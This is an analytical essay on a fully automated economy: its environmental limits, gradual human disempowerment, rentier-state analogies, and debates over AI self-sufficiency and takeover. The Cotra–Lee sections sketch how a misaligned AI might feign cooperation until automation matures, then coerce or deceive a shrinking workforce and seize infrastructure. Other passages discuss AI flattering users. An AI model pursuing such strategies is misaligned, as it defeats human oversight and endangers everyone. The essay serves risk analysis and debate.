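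Every part of the system is designed to last one year. If the system covered a tenth of the land, the film alone would produce 1.5 billion tonnes of waste a year, including about 1 billion tonnes of plastic, more than twice the world's current plastic production. There would be a further 16 billion tonnes of iron, mostly in the pylons and batteries. The film also contains lead, which rain could wash out of torn sheets. Once growth ended, short-lived panels would lose their advantage and owners could switch to durable ones. If growth continued, the machines would fill that tenth of the land in fewer than five doublings and then need more.

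Synthetic food could reduce the need for farmland. *Radical Energy Abundance*, an essay by the head of a company that makes fuel from sunlight and air, suggests that by 2050 solar-powered chemistry might produce most of people's food on 0.1% of the land. If that means 0.1% of all land, Binder's panels would supply about 6 terawatts on that area, and the process would have to turn about a sixth of that power into food energy. This is physically plausible, but the essay relies on early studies. Freeing farmland would also protect nature only if nobody then covered it with panels.

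### Moving industry into space

Shulman calculates that the million watts per person that the Earth might sustain could run 50,000 AI systems as energy-efficient as a human brain, or 10,000 robots that each used as much power as a human body. He expects waste heat to push industry off the planet eventually. Space has far more sunlight and far more room to get rid of heat, and computing would be easy to move there because chips in orbit could send their results back to Earth.

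Other industries would be harder to move. Data centres are only a small part of Binder's fastest-growing economy, so moving them would leave the mines and smelters in place. Power from space would not solve the heat problem either. *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024) describes Justin Lewis-Weber's proposal for a lunar factory that would copy itself, build parts for solar power stations and launch them into orbit around the Earth. Neither the panels nor the mining for them would be on Earth, but any electricity sent to the ground would still become heat there.

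The most detailed plan for starting such an industry comes from *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016). The first machines landed on the Moon would be modern but too few to copy themselves, unlike the complete factory that the 1980 NASA team imagined. Operators on Earth would use them to build cruder equipment, comparable to that of the 1700s, and each generation of equipment would then make a more advanced one until the industry could produce its own computer chips. Earth would supply the electronics until then. Metzger and colleagues argue that the chips must eventually be made on the Moon because a growing industry would soon need more of them than anyone could afford to launch.

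In their model, 12 tonnes of equipment landed over about 20 years grows into 156 tonnes of industry with 60 humanoid robots. Landing 41 tonnes and manufacturing faster yields up to 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. They claim that within another few decades this industry could have millions of times the industrial capacity of the United States. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates that the landings would require launching 48 to 168 tonnes into low Earth orbit. Including a crewed lunar outpost, the programme would cost less than 30% of the combined civil space budgets of the International Space Station's partner countries.

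These figures are encouraging but very rough. Metzger and colleagues leave out the cost of developing the technology and controlling the robots from Earth. They write that the Moon has every element a healthy industry needs, whereas *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) relies on asteroid material for full closure. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) is more cautious about dates. It describes robotic production of a limited range of goods as credible over the next few decades, and growth with imported components as a useful intermediate step.

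On these schedules, the move would come too late. An economy on Earth that doubled every year and ran on fusion would cause 12°C of warming in ten years, half the time Metzger and colleagues allow for start-up alone. Even after start-up, a lunar industry would be very small at first. Its 40,000 tonnes of equipment would have to double ten times to reach about 40 million tonnes, half the weight of the steel that the United States makes in a year.

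But an economy capable of warming the Earth that much would not need to follow a plan from the 2010s. After five doublings, it could land far more than 41 tonnes, and capable robots might skip the primitive stages. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) predicts that off-planet industry will depend on the Earth's factories, energy and scientific facilities for most of its start-up period. A large economy on Earth would therefore make the move easier, as long as it started building in space well before it reached the heat limit.

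Owners would have little reason to move industry into space early. A factory on Earth is close to its suppliers and customers, and its waste heat harms everyone but costs the owner almost nothing. The pressure Shulman describes would become strong only when heat began to interfere with the machines, which can tolerate much more heat than people can. A tax on waste heat or a limit on energy use could lead owners to move sooner. Without either, industry might expand into space while continuing to expand on Earth.

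### Restoration by robots

Cheap robot labour could also repair some of the damage, as the NASA team expected. Published cost estimates are hard to find, but a rough calculation supports part of the claim. Suppose it takes 500 hours to clear a hectare of mined land, spread soil and plant trees. Human labour at $30 an hour would cost $15,000. Robots could do the work for about 8% of that, or $1,200, by Binder's estimate. But the trees would still take decades to grow, and labour could not bring back extinct species.

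Recycling would do little to reduce mining while the economy grew quickly. If machines last ten years and their number doubles every year, recycling all the machines that wear out would supply only about 0.1% of the material needed for new ones, because so few were built ten years earlier. Recycling would help more with panels that last a year, because the old ones could provide about half the material for the new ones. If growth stopped, recycling could supply nearly all the material needed.

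For carbon removal, energy matters more than labour. Capturing a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air now takes roughly 2 megawatt-hours. A fossil-fuelled economy might emit a trillion tonnes in three years. Removing that much would take as much energy as the world now uses in 11 years, but solar panels on a tenth of the land could supply it in less than five months. A rich economy with clean power could therefore reverse much of the rise in carbon dioxide, though finding somewhere to store the gas would be another enormous project.

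Someone would still have to divert power from other uses to remove the carbon dioxide. A coal plant emits about a tonne of it for each megawatt-hour of electricity, and removing it later would take about twice as much energy as the coal provided. Burning coal first might still look attractive to a country that expected energy to become abundant, but a rival could skip the clean-up and use the energy for more factories. O'Neill and colleagues argue that the world already has the technology to stop climate change, but that economic structures, misinformation and vested interests prevent people from using it. Cheap robots would lower the cost of restoration without removing any of these obstacles.

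### An end to growth as the goal

O'Neill and colleagues would rather change the economy's purpose. They belong to the post-growth school of economics, which holds that rich countries should pursue well-being, equality and environmental sustainability instead of a larger GDP. They argue that advanced AI is more dangerous in an economy organized around endless growth because companies that compete for profit and speed will build AI that serves those ends. Better technology would not reduce the environmental damage by itself, since more efficient factories usually produce more. In the worst case, a superintelligent AI might pursue growth at humanity's expense, treating people as resources for its own expansion.

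One proposed alternative is "satisficing", which means meeting several needs at once without pushing any single goal to the extreme. The proposal uses the Doughnut as a guide. This is the economist Kate Raworth's diagram of the space between a minimum standard of living and the limits of the Earth's natural systems. Governments would cap or heavily tax the use of energy and materials, including the energy used by data centres. AI companies would become non-profit organisations under collective ownership, possibly as part of an international research institution. Developers would favour tools that help people with particular tasks over systems that make decisions for them. Governments could guarantee work for people who lost their jobs, in areas such as education and environmental restoration.

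The caps are the most useful of these proposals because they would limit the damage directly. A cap on heat from fuels and reactors, for example, would work whether the machines made cars or computer chips. It would also give owners a reason to move industry into space early.

The claim about AI's goals is weaker. O'Neill and colleagues write that developing AI in a growth economy would amount to training it to pursue exponential growth. But developers train AI systems on text and particular tasks, not on GDP, and it is unclear how the economy's aims would become the system's own. Satisficing would not guarantee safety either, because an AI told to provide enough food for everyone might keep building farms and power plants to make shortages ever less likely. The argument is more convincing when applied to the owners, who would choose what to build and when to stop.

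Stopping growth would not require anyone to be poor. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take between three and four doublings of physical output, while direct warming from waste heat would reach 3°C only after eight, even without solar power. Mining on that scale would still do great harm before the planet became that hot. If the economy doubled every year, it would go from the first level of output to the second in four or five years, so governments would need to agree on the limits before growth began.

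The main objection is that rivals would outgrow anyone who stopped. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, and he doubts that every country would resist the temptation. O'Neill and colleagues propose international control of AI, which would remove the problem if all the major powers accepted it. A country that adopted the rest of their programme alone would protect its own land from mines and solar farms, but its rivals would still change its climate.

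## The case that people would lose control

Caps on energy use, taxes on waste heat and orders to restore mined land would work only if people could still enforce them. They might lose that power gradually, through many ordinary decisions to replace people with machines. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment, and it could happen even if every AI system did what its user asked. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, might also take control deliberately.

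### Steel for robots, robots for steel

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander gave a simple example of an economy without people in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders want a comfortable retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but the profit always serves something a person wants.

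Alexander then imagines that an algorithm replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers and software replaces the chief executive. Each change raises profits, so the shareholders have reason to approve it. Next, an automated investment fund buys the shares, and the company's batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between factories. The company does as much business as before, but nobody works for it, owns it directly or uses its products.

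Two such companies could keep each other in business. One buys only steel and makes only mining robots, while the other buys only mining robots and makes only steel. Each sells its product for money or for the other's product at a low enough price, so neither needs a human customer. The pair can grow as long as the average robot produces more steel over its life than went into building it. For example, a robot that contains one tonne of steel and produces two tonnes before it wears out provides enough steel for two new robots. Alexander imagines the companies eventually filling the universe with steel and mining robots.

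He admitted that he did not know enough to say whether a whole economy could form a loop like this. Binder later answered the physical part of the question by calculating that, if machines can do all the work, the roughly 400 industries in his model can double in about a year while buying only from one another. The calculation does not explain why anyone would set up such an economy.

Alexander doubted that anyone would deliberately create a closed loop of companies that sell only to each other. The first companies had to sell to people, and later companies could sell to those, so he reasoned that every company should exist because of some human demand. Every investment fund should also hold money that ultimately belongs to a person. Someone rich could pay for a closed loop but would gain nothing from it. Alexander therefore expected loops to form only by accident, as when two pricing algorithms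 raised the price of a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million.

Small errors could also add up. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and the final customer, and each deviates slightly from what its own customer wants, the mine could end up doing something that no person wants. If each company preserved 99% of the purpose it received and the losses compounded, only 37% would remain after a hundred steps. If each preserved 95%, less than 1% would remain. Real supply chains do better because people stop buying products they don't want, and the lost sales force suppliers to adjust. But that correction weakens as people buy a smaller share of what companies sell.

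Alexander did not expect this future, because he thought a superintelligent AI would probably emerge from a laboratory before companies had time to build an economy around it. His essay is best read as describing where automation might lead if AI improved more slowly than he expected.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes how a closed loop could form without anyone intending it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he tells several versions of a story about what he calls the production web. The story begins with software that advises managers and soon manages their staff directly. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. Another version of the software does engineering work, including improving the management software.

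Automated companies prefer to trade with one another because human partners slow down negotiations. Before long, a group of these companies includes suppliers of materials, real estate, construction and utilities, as well as manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. The group can then supply nearly everything it needs and operate without buying from anyone else.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a paper on the risks AI poses to whole societies, describes a scenario in which the quality of life at first improves in almost every country. Some people who lose their jobs receive enough severance pay to retire. But the companies' software has learned its goals by imitating business leaders. These goals are some mixture of profit, size, market share and status, stored in networks of numbers that nobody can read. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing, and even the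 companies' own boards cannot tell whether the software is serving people or only keeping them content.

By the time people agree that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and supply people's basic needs, so stopping them would mean decades of hardship and perhaps famine. As in Dick's "Autofac", people receive the goods but cannot make the factories stop. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen people depend on.

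Oxygen is the least plausible item on this list. Burning 10 trillion tonnes of coal, about ten times the world's proven reserves, would use up only about 2% of the oxygen in the air. Farmland and a tolerable climate would disappear much sooner.

Critch argues that the order of events hardly matters. In one version companies automate their managers first, and in another their engineers. In a third, governments demand detailed reports on how companies spend their money and how this benefits society. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich, so the stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. In each version, competition favours whoever removes the slowest people from the process, and people end up with no control.

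He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one gets distracted, that person soon catches up, and it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave. Similarly, closing or reforming a single company would achieve little if a competitor took over its business. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure and also make each AI system safer.

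In Critch's fastest version, a factory takes about six hours to build and then produces five more factories a day. If every factory kept running, the number of factories would grow sixfold every day, whereas Binder's economy doubles in a year. The industrial data doesn't support such a speed, and Critch takes no position on how fast events would move. The slower versions are more credible because each step resembles something that companies already do.

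Critch and Russell point to real cases of harm that nobody was clearly responsible for, or that people could not easily end. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of American shares within minutes. People reversed the damage afterwards, but share prices are much easier to restore than ruined farmland. People built the fossil-fuel industry, yet governments struggle to regulate it or shut it down, partly because oil companies interfere with the rules. Dependence can develop in nature too. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else, and then have to protect the trees to survive.

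These comparisons support the claim that a harmful industry can be hard to stop, but they are weaker evidence that one could continue against everyone's wishes. The oil industry survives largely because its owners profit, its workers want their jobs and its customers need fuel.

An automated company could also remain under control. If its software faithfully served the shareholders, it could negotiate as quickly as its rivals and still leave farmland alone when the shareholders asked. The production web becomes dangerous if the companies' goals drift from their owners' goals without anyone noticing, or if the owners want to stop but none dares to stop first. Critch and Russell include both problems in their story. Better-designed AI systems might prevent the drift, which is a form of misalignment spread across many companies. The owners' reluctance to stop first would remain even if every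 system did what its owners asked.

### Why the economy serves people now

Another argument that people would gradually lose control starts with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. People deliberately influence these systems by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence the more important reason. It is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

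In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. Companies pay people to work, people spend the money on what they want, and companies earn money by producing it. If machines did the work, wages would no longer support this spending. Unless governments redistributed the income, companies would increasingly produce for whoever owned or controlled the machines.

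Companies would have several reasons to replace workers with AI. A company that insisted on human supervision would be slower than its rivals. Training a person takes years, while copying an AI system requires only more computing power. Employers must also pay minimum wages and payroll taxes and follow safety rules, few of which have an equivalent for AI. Expectations could speed up the process, because students and employers who expect a job to disappear stop investing in the skills it requires, and companies then need AI to do the work.

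People could lose influence while becoming richer. Suppose they now consume 80% of output, the economy doubles every year, and their consumption doubles over ten years. Their share of output would then fall to about 0.16%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The economy would look healthy by the usual measures, but nearly all activity would serve purposes that most people had not chosen and might not understand.

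In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet even basic needs. Machines could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and companies might stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on. Food and housing might become unaffordable even if entertainment and medicines, which mostly require thought to produce, stayed cheap.

Relative disempowerment need not leave people destitute, because a tiny share of an enormous economy could still feed and house everyone if the law protected people's property and if the owners of the machines could not buy up the farmland. Both conditions depend on the government.

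### Culture and the state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and run the administration. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need limits how badly even a dictator can treat the population. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can delay an order, and a government that harms the families of its own police risks a coup. People can also revolt as a last resort.

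AI could remove each of these limits. Governments could tax AI companies instead of workers, replace soldiers with autonomous weapons and use surveillance to stop protests before they grow. They would have good reasons to start using AI, such as reducing corruption, speeding up services and keeping up with better-armed rivals. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft, explain and carry out laws. If the laws became too complex for people to understand without AI, voters could replace the politicians without changing much of what the government did.

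The argument about culture is more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues compare ideas and customs to living things that compete to spread. Harmful ideas have always needed human followers, and a community that adopted a very destructive ideology tended to collapse, which ended the ideology too. If AI systems wrote, selected and read most of what circulated, an idea could keep spreading however much it hurt people. AI could also produce and test new ideas faster than societies learned to resist them. People took years to learn how to deal with spam and social media addiction, and persuasive AI companions may be harder to resist.

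They describe "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as an early sign. Users posted their conversations with it online, and companies included those posts in the training data for later models. A short prompt can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. However, the harm was small, and companies usually adjust their products to prevent such behaviour. The case shows that behaviour can spread through AI training data, but not that people would be unable to correct it.

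### How one loss leads to another

Governments could try to protect people from the economy, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people depend even more on the government at a time when it depended less on them, because they would be receiving money from the state rather than funding it. A government that disliked their demands could threaten to cut the payments, and they could no longer threaten to withhold their taxes or their work.

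Other remedies have the same weakness, because they protect one part of society by relying more on another, which may not be able to carry the burden. If governments regulated AI-generated news and entertainment, they would gain more power over what voters knew. If voters gained more direct power over government, whoever shaped public opinion would have more influence over the state, and AI systems might increasingly be what shapes it.

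Losing control in one area can also cause people to lose it in another. A company that replaces its workers earns more and can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising against regulation, as tobacco companies did for decades. Looser rules then let it automate faster. Meanwhile, the workers it dismissed have less money to support unions, newspapers and political campaigns that might oppose it. No one has to plan this, since the company wants profit, the government wants growth and consumers want cheaper products.

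Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that people also react to what they expect. Even a sound bank will fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. The belief that AI will make people powerless could similarly provoke mass opposition long before AI had that effect. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity. He also cites the historian Alex Roland's view that a technology creates new options but people decide whether to take them.

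This exposes a gap in the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who explain why people might fail to organise but say little about what would happen if they succeeded. Jedlička does not show that the opposition would win, though. A general strike can stop an economy only if it needs workers, so people would have to resist before automation was complete, when many of them might still be benefiting from it.

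### What oil states show

Some governments, known as rentier states, live on income from a resource, usually oil, and so depend less on their people's work. Binder points out that rulers with oil wells can ignore their citizens and often do, and he warns that "full automation could make every state a petrostate". He compares workers to the horses that pulled ploughs and carried cavalry until engines replaced them. A state with few people but many automated factories could also have a stronger army than a much more populous country without them, so even military rivalry would no longer give rulers a reason to look after a large population.

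*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) develops the comparison. In most countries, schools, roads and fair courts make people more productive, which increases the taxes they pay. An oil state earns little extra from better schools, so it has a financial reason to build only what it needs to extract and export oil. A state that taxed AI companies would be in the same position. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but the government would gain no revenue by paying for them.

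Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Resources supply about 30% in Norway, a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse is taking hold if other governments came to depend on taxes from AI companies nearly as much as these three depend on resources.

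Drago and Laine's own figures show that the share of revenue a government gets from resources is a poor indicator of how it treats people. Norway and Congo get about the same share, yet Norway is one of the world's richest democracies and Congo is among the five poorest countries. They emphasise that Congo has $24 trillion of untapped minerals, while almost three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. But untapped minerals do not fund a government, and the World Bank attributes much of the country's poverty to conflict, instability and authoritarian rule. Resource wealth may have contributed to these problems, but comparing Congo with Norway cannot show how much.

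Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, when autocrats who would rule for decades came to power. From 1995 to 2014, both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, still above the average of 89 for sub-Saharan Africa. Oman's government had expanded public services quickly, while a small group around Equatorial Guinea's president kept control of the oil money.

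Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to what rulers think they must do to stay in power. They expect oil-rich rulers to enrich themselves and provide little welfare unless the rulers see a threat that makes generosity worthwhile. This makes Oman a less reassuring model for an automated economy. If a ruler shares wealth partly to prevent a revolt, surveillance and robot soldiers could remove that reason for sharing it.

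Norway is a different kind of exception because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Its citizens still vote, and its government still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil. Norway therefore shows that strong institutions can survive a large income from resources, but not that they could survive if the government needed neither its people's taxes nor their work.

Malik (2017), in *Rethinking the Rentier Curse*, a study of Arab economies, argues that foreign aid, money sent home by workers abroad and income from government manipulation of the economy can hold back development as oil does. Profits from AI could plausibly have the same effect. The effect might be stronger, as Drago and Laine point out, because oil eventually runs out and oil states still need people as officials and soldiers. An oil state therefore has a long-term reason to educate its people that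 a fully automated state would lack.

On the other hand, once an automated economy had doubled ten times, only about 1% of its output could give everyone the living standards of a wealthy American. A ruler would need very little goodwill to give that much away. But Equatorial Guinea's government failed to prevent many deaths of young children, even though it had the money to do so.

The argument for gradual disempowerment therefore depends most on the premise that people would lose their legal powers after they stopped being economically useful. They would still own shares, vote and have rights when the last job was automated. The argument fails if courts, police and AI systems continue to respect those rights when nobody has an economic reason to. Oil states provide some evidence that rulers who need people less treat them worse, but the exceptions are too important to call this a general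 rule.

### An AI that still needs people

A misaligned AI that wanted to get rid of people today would still need them to operate its power plants, repair its cooling systems, make its chips and mine the materials for all of these. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain current AI systems. If those people all died, the systems would soon stop working.

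Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes a test for when this dependence would end. AI systems would be self-sufficient if they could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would need robots to maintain the power grid, mine quartz, turn it into silicon, etch the chips and put up new buildings. Later they would have to find new raw materials when the old ones ran out, and cope with the heat and pollution from their factories. This is close to the NASA team's idea of full closure. For a hostile AI, the last few per cent of parts, repairs and know-how would be the hardest to do without, as they were for the lunar factory.

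An automated economy would solve this problem for the AI. Companies would build the robots, mines and chip factories for profit, so the AI would not have to build them in secret. Cotra expects AI companies and their suppliers to compete to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, with delays of at most a couple of years. A misaligned AI would have a good reason to cooperate until the work was finished. Forethought notes that many routes to an AI takeover involve controlling new physical infrastructure, so a faster industrial explosion could allow a takeover sooner.

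People would also lose their simplest defence, cutting the power, which the NASA team proposed for its lunar factory. If robots ran the power stations and farms on Earth, people could not easily cut off the AI's electricity, and doing so might leave them without food.

Cotra acknowledges that an AI could seize power before it was self-sufficient. It could bribe, deceive or threaten people into doing the work it needed. This would be difficult with tens of millions of workers, many of whom could refuse or sabotage the equipment. It would be much easier if automation had reduced the number to a few thousand, since the AI might then manage with a small group of prisoners or willing supporters. Cotra therefore wants researchers to track how many people the AI industry cannot do without.

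Lee doubts that the number would fall so low. A robot may do 99% of a job and still need somebody for the other 1%, and these leftover tasks are scattered around the world. If a part depends on a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine when the machinery breaks. Other people have to climb telephone poles and pull cables through crawl spaces. Lee thinks a society in which AI made all the important decisions would still need tens of millions of people to support it.

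But he accepts that an AI could run such a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people would not put up with it. Forethought expects companies to adopt much the same arrangement voluntarily, because it would make manual workers more productive. If people became used to taking instructions from AI at work, a misaligned system might not need force at first, as long as its orders looked like ordinary work.

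Much of the knowledge an AI would need is not written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because the thousands of specialists who knew which settings prevent which faults would be gone. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. But a hostile AI that had lost its human experts would have limited time for trial and error, because it would have to learn how to make new chips before too many of its old ones failed.

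Cotra and Lee disagree most about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. They agree that better and cheaper robots would make it happen sooner. Cotra adds that a very intelligent AI might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks such machines could require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

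The case for a takeover depends most on the premise that an AI would want to take control, which none of these estimates can test. If the AI systems running an automated economy had no goals that conflicted with their instructions, they would have no reason to turn on people, even if they no longer needed human labour. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that almost any large goal would give them a reason. Input-output tables and construction times cannot test that claim, but they can help to show when people would become dispensable. An AI that seized power before then would have to keep millions of people alive and working, whereas afterwards their survival would depend on what the AI wanted.

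## The case that owners and governments would keep control

At the start of full automation, people would own every mine, factory and robot, and they would still have votes, courts and armies. Those who expect humans to keep control doubt that people would give all this up or lose it without noticing.

### Who owns the ore

In Alexander's example, two companies sell only steel and mining robots to each other. The economist Robert Murphy replied within a month in *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016), an article for the Foundation for Economic Education, an American group that promotes free markets. He pointed out that somebody has to own the iron ore, and if people own it, the robots cannot multiply until those people agree to sell it. Murphy compares the danger to overgrazing on public land, and he would assign property rights in the solar system too if robots began to fill it.

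Murphy also argues that every price depends on a final customer. Land that grows grapes is expensive because people enjoy wine. A company would lose money and close if its products never led to anything a customer valued. He adds that a closed loop would break the laws of thermodynamics, but this objection fails because ore and energy enter the loop from outside.

The point about ore is a good answer to the fear that an economy without people could start by accident, since the first owner can refuse to sell. But refusing is hard when the price is good. Suppose a sale earns the owner $1 billion, and the factories built from the ore do $10 billion of damage, spread evenly over 8 billion people. The owner's share of the damage is $1.25, so every owner could gain by selling while people as a whole ended up worse off. Owning the ore does not solve this, because much of the damage is to the climate,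 which nobody owns.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a broad case in *Liberalism Forever* that markets and democracy can handle such problems. They see side effects like these as failures to bargain, and expect AI to make bargaining cheaper and damage easier to measure and tax. They also write that side effects almost never reach everyone everywhere. That may be true of the civilisation they have in mind, which is spread over many planets, but on a single planet carbon dioxide and waste heat reach everyone.

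The ore may also belong to a company run by software. Its shareholders are people, but the program that handles sales is instructed to maximise profit and will sell whenever the price is high enough. The owners have then legally consented to the sale, although none of them may have thought about it.

A reader of Murphy's *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), a blog post about the article, asked what would stop efficient robots from lawfully buying all the land and ore. Murphy compared robots to enslaved people in the United States in 1855, who could not have built a separate economy unless their owners chose to free them. The reader replied that the original owners could still sell their property, spend the money and end up on charity without anyone breaking a law. Goldstein and Salib would give legal rights to AI systems that have their own goals, because they think such systems would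 behave better if they had something to lose. Murphy's defence therefore depends on a law that some people on his side of the argument want to change.

It also depends on enforcement. When the same reader asked what would happen if robots ignored property rights, Murphy said that a robot going crazy and killing everyone would be a different problem. But owners can lose their property without any robot going crazy. In most countries the state owns the minerals underground, so a government can allow mining that local people oppose. If machines also did the work of police and soldiers, an owner's refusal would have an effect only if whoever commanded those machines respected it.

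### What shareholders can lose

People can own a company without understanding what it does or being able to redirect it. Suppose 10,000 people own an iron mine through shares. At first, human directors approve every large sale, but they later let software handle sales because it gets better prices. The software commits 15 years of output to a robot maker, which supplies and repairs the mine's machines in return.

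The shareholders soon stop understanding the business. The software makes thousands of deals a day with other companies' software. Its reports accurately describe the main customer as a maker of industrial equipment, but nobody can tell whether the ore ends up in tractors or in robots that clear forests for solar farms.

When the shareholders discover that the mine's output goes into the robots, they vote to sell it to someone else. The vote is valid, but the penalty for breaking the contract is more than the mine is worth. The robot maker would also take back its repair machines, and nobody else knows how to run the mine. The shareholders still own every share, and their dividends have risen every year, but they cannot make the mine serve another purpose. They could close it, but they would lose their income.

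Governments can weaken ownership without taking anyone's shares. Behar (2026), in *Trump is driving capital out of capitalism*, lists the rights that come with a share, including voting for the board of directors, receiving information and raising concerns with managers. He argues that this arrangement is breaking down under the current American administration. Shareholders who lost these rights could still receive dividends, but they would have little control over the company.

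### Advisers that tell the truth

An AI adviser that faithfully served the mine's shareholders could have read every contract and warned them before the software committed 15 years of output. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, uses this kind of adviser to challenge the idea of gradual disempowerment in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that the most convincing versions of the idea either require misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in power. He guesses that everyone losing control despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

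Davidson thinks the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the governments of the countries where they operate could probably agree to stop competition from taking away their power. They are a small group and deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI assistants would warn them if they were about to lose control. Competition does not require them to give their machines away either, since an owner can let AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits. The process would also be slow enough for people to study it and to put millions of AI systems to work on making AI more faithful.

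Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that this depends on what "aligned" means. An AI system may do what its developer wants and still serve a company or a state rather than the people nominally in charge of that institution. If a government's AI served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving decisions they no longer made. Kulveit compares them to the British king. The tax office still collects money in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. If the AI instead served the president personally, it could turn a republic into a dictatorship.

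Another reader objected that British kings knew they were losing their powers, since Parliament took them by force and executed Charles I. This weakens the comparison, because it suggests that rulers resist when they see this happening. Davidson likewise asks why officials with truthful advisers would not notice the problem and change the AI's goals.

One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that leaders might understand the danger and accept it anyway. Someone could agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let AI take over afterwards. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might not agree on how to divide the benefits.

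Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. People often prefer flattery to warnings, so companies that compete for users might stop offering truthful AI on uncomfortable subjects. The people who still wanted truthful AI might control less than 1% of the world's wealth. He found this argument more convincing than he had expected, but he still thinks the outcome is unlikely, because AI has to be accurate where users can check it, and that accuracy might carry over to subjects where they can't. His main complaint is that the paper by Kulveit and colleagues is too abstract, and another reader also asked for more concrete scenarios.

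Honest advisers may not be enough to protect people who have little to bargain with. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* uses the analogy of monkeys that live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of them have human representatives who sincerely argue for their interests, but people make all the important decisions, and some human organisations care only about their own growth and security. The representatives can see what is happening, but their ability to stop it depends on what the monkeys own and which of their rights the city respects. Davidson's argument is therefore much more reassuring for presidents and chief executives than for everyone else.

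### Living on the machines' income

If machines did all the work, their owners would receive nearly all the income, up from the 20 to 40% that capital has historically earned in developed countries. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that inequality could then grow. At present, a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as rich people accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and wages rise. Robots would remove this limit on inequality because they could use the extra hammers themselves.

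Most Americans own little of the capital that would become more productive. The richest 1% of households hold 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorest half hold 1%. About 42% of Americans own no shares at all. Many poorer families have much of their wealth in their homes, which contribute nothing to a robot factory. If all income went to shareholders in these proportions and output grew a hundredfold, the poorest half would together receive as much as the whole country produces today. People without shares would still get nothing.

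The gap would then widen if some people saved more than others. Trammell and Patel expect wealthy families to make more use of trusts that stop their heirs from spending the money quickly. Suppose such a trust starts with 0.1% of all capital, earns 60% a year and reinvests everything, while everyone else spends half of what they earn. It would own half of all capital after about 33 years. By then the economy would be about 12,000 times its original size, far more than the Earth could support, so growth would probably stop first. But the trust shows how a closed loop could form without breaking Murphy's rules, since its machines would be following a human owner's past instructions to build more machines.

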